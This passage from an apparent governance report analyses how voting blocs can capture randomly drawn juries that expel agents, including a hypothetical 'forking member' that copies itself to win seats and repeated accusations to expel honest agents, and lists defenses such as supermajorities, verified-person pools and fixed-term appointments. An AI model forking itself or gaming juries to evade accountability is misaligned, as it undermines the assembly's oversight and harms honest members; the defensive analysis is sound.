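| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

A larger jury protects well against a small bloc but much less against a large one. A bloc with a 50% share captures half of all juries with an odd number of seats, whatever their size. Above 50%, adding seats makes capture more likely.

Small risks also add up over many cases. A bloc with 20% of the electorate has a 35% chance of capturing at least one 15-member jury in 100 cases, so an attacker may keep bringing accusations until it gets a jury it controls. Each wrongful expulsion of an honest agent increases the bloc's share of the electorate, which makes the next capture easier. If a bloc has 40 out of 100 agents and expels 20 honest ones, its share rises from 40% to 50%.

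The assembly could require ten of the 15 jurors to agree before it expels anyone. The chance that a bloc with a 40% share can expel an honest agent on its own then falls from 21% to 3%. But six jurors can then protect a guilty member, and the bloc gets at least six seats 60% of the time.

Changing who can serve is more effective than changing the number of votes required. If the assembly draws five jurors from all 39 agents, the forking member and its copies have a 53% chance of holding a majority. If it instead draws them from the 20 verified people and gives each person at most one seat, the forking member would have to rent other people's credentials or bribe jurors to get a majority.

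The jurors on an independent or police jury come from outside the group, so a bloc gains no seats by growing. The attacker then targets whoever appoints the jurors. Appointing them for fixed terms, before anyone knows which cases they will hear, makes it harder to choose a jury for a particular result.

For a random jury, the assembly should also close the candidate list before it generates the random number used to select jurors. Otherwise, an attacker who knew the number could keep creating identities until enough of them won seats.
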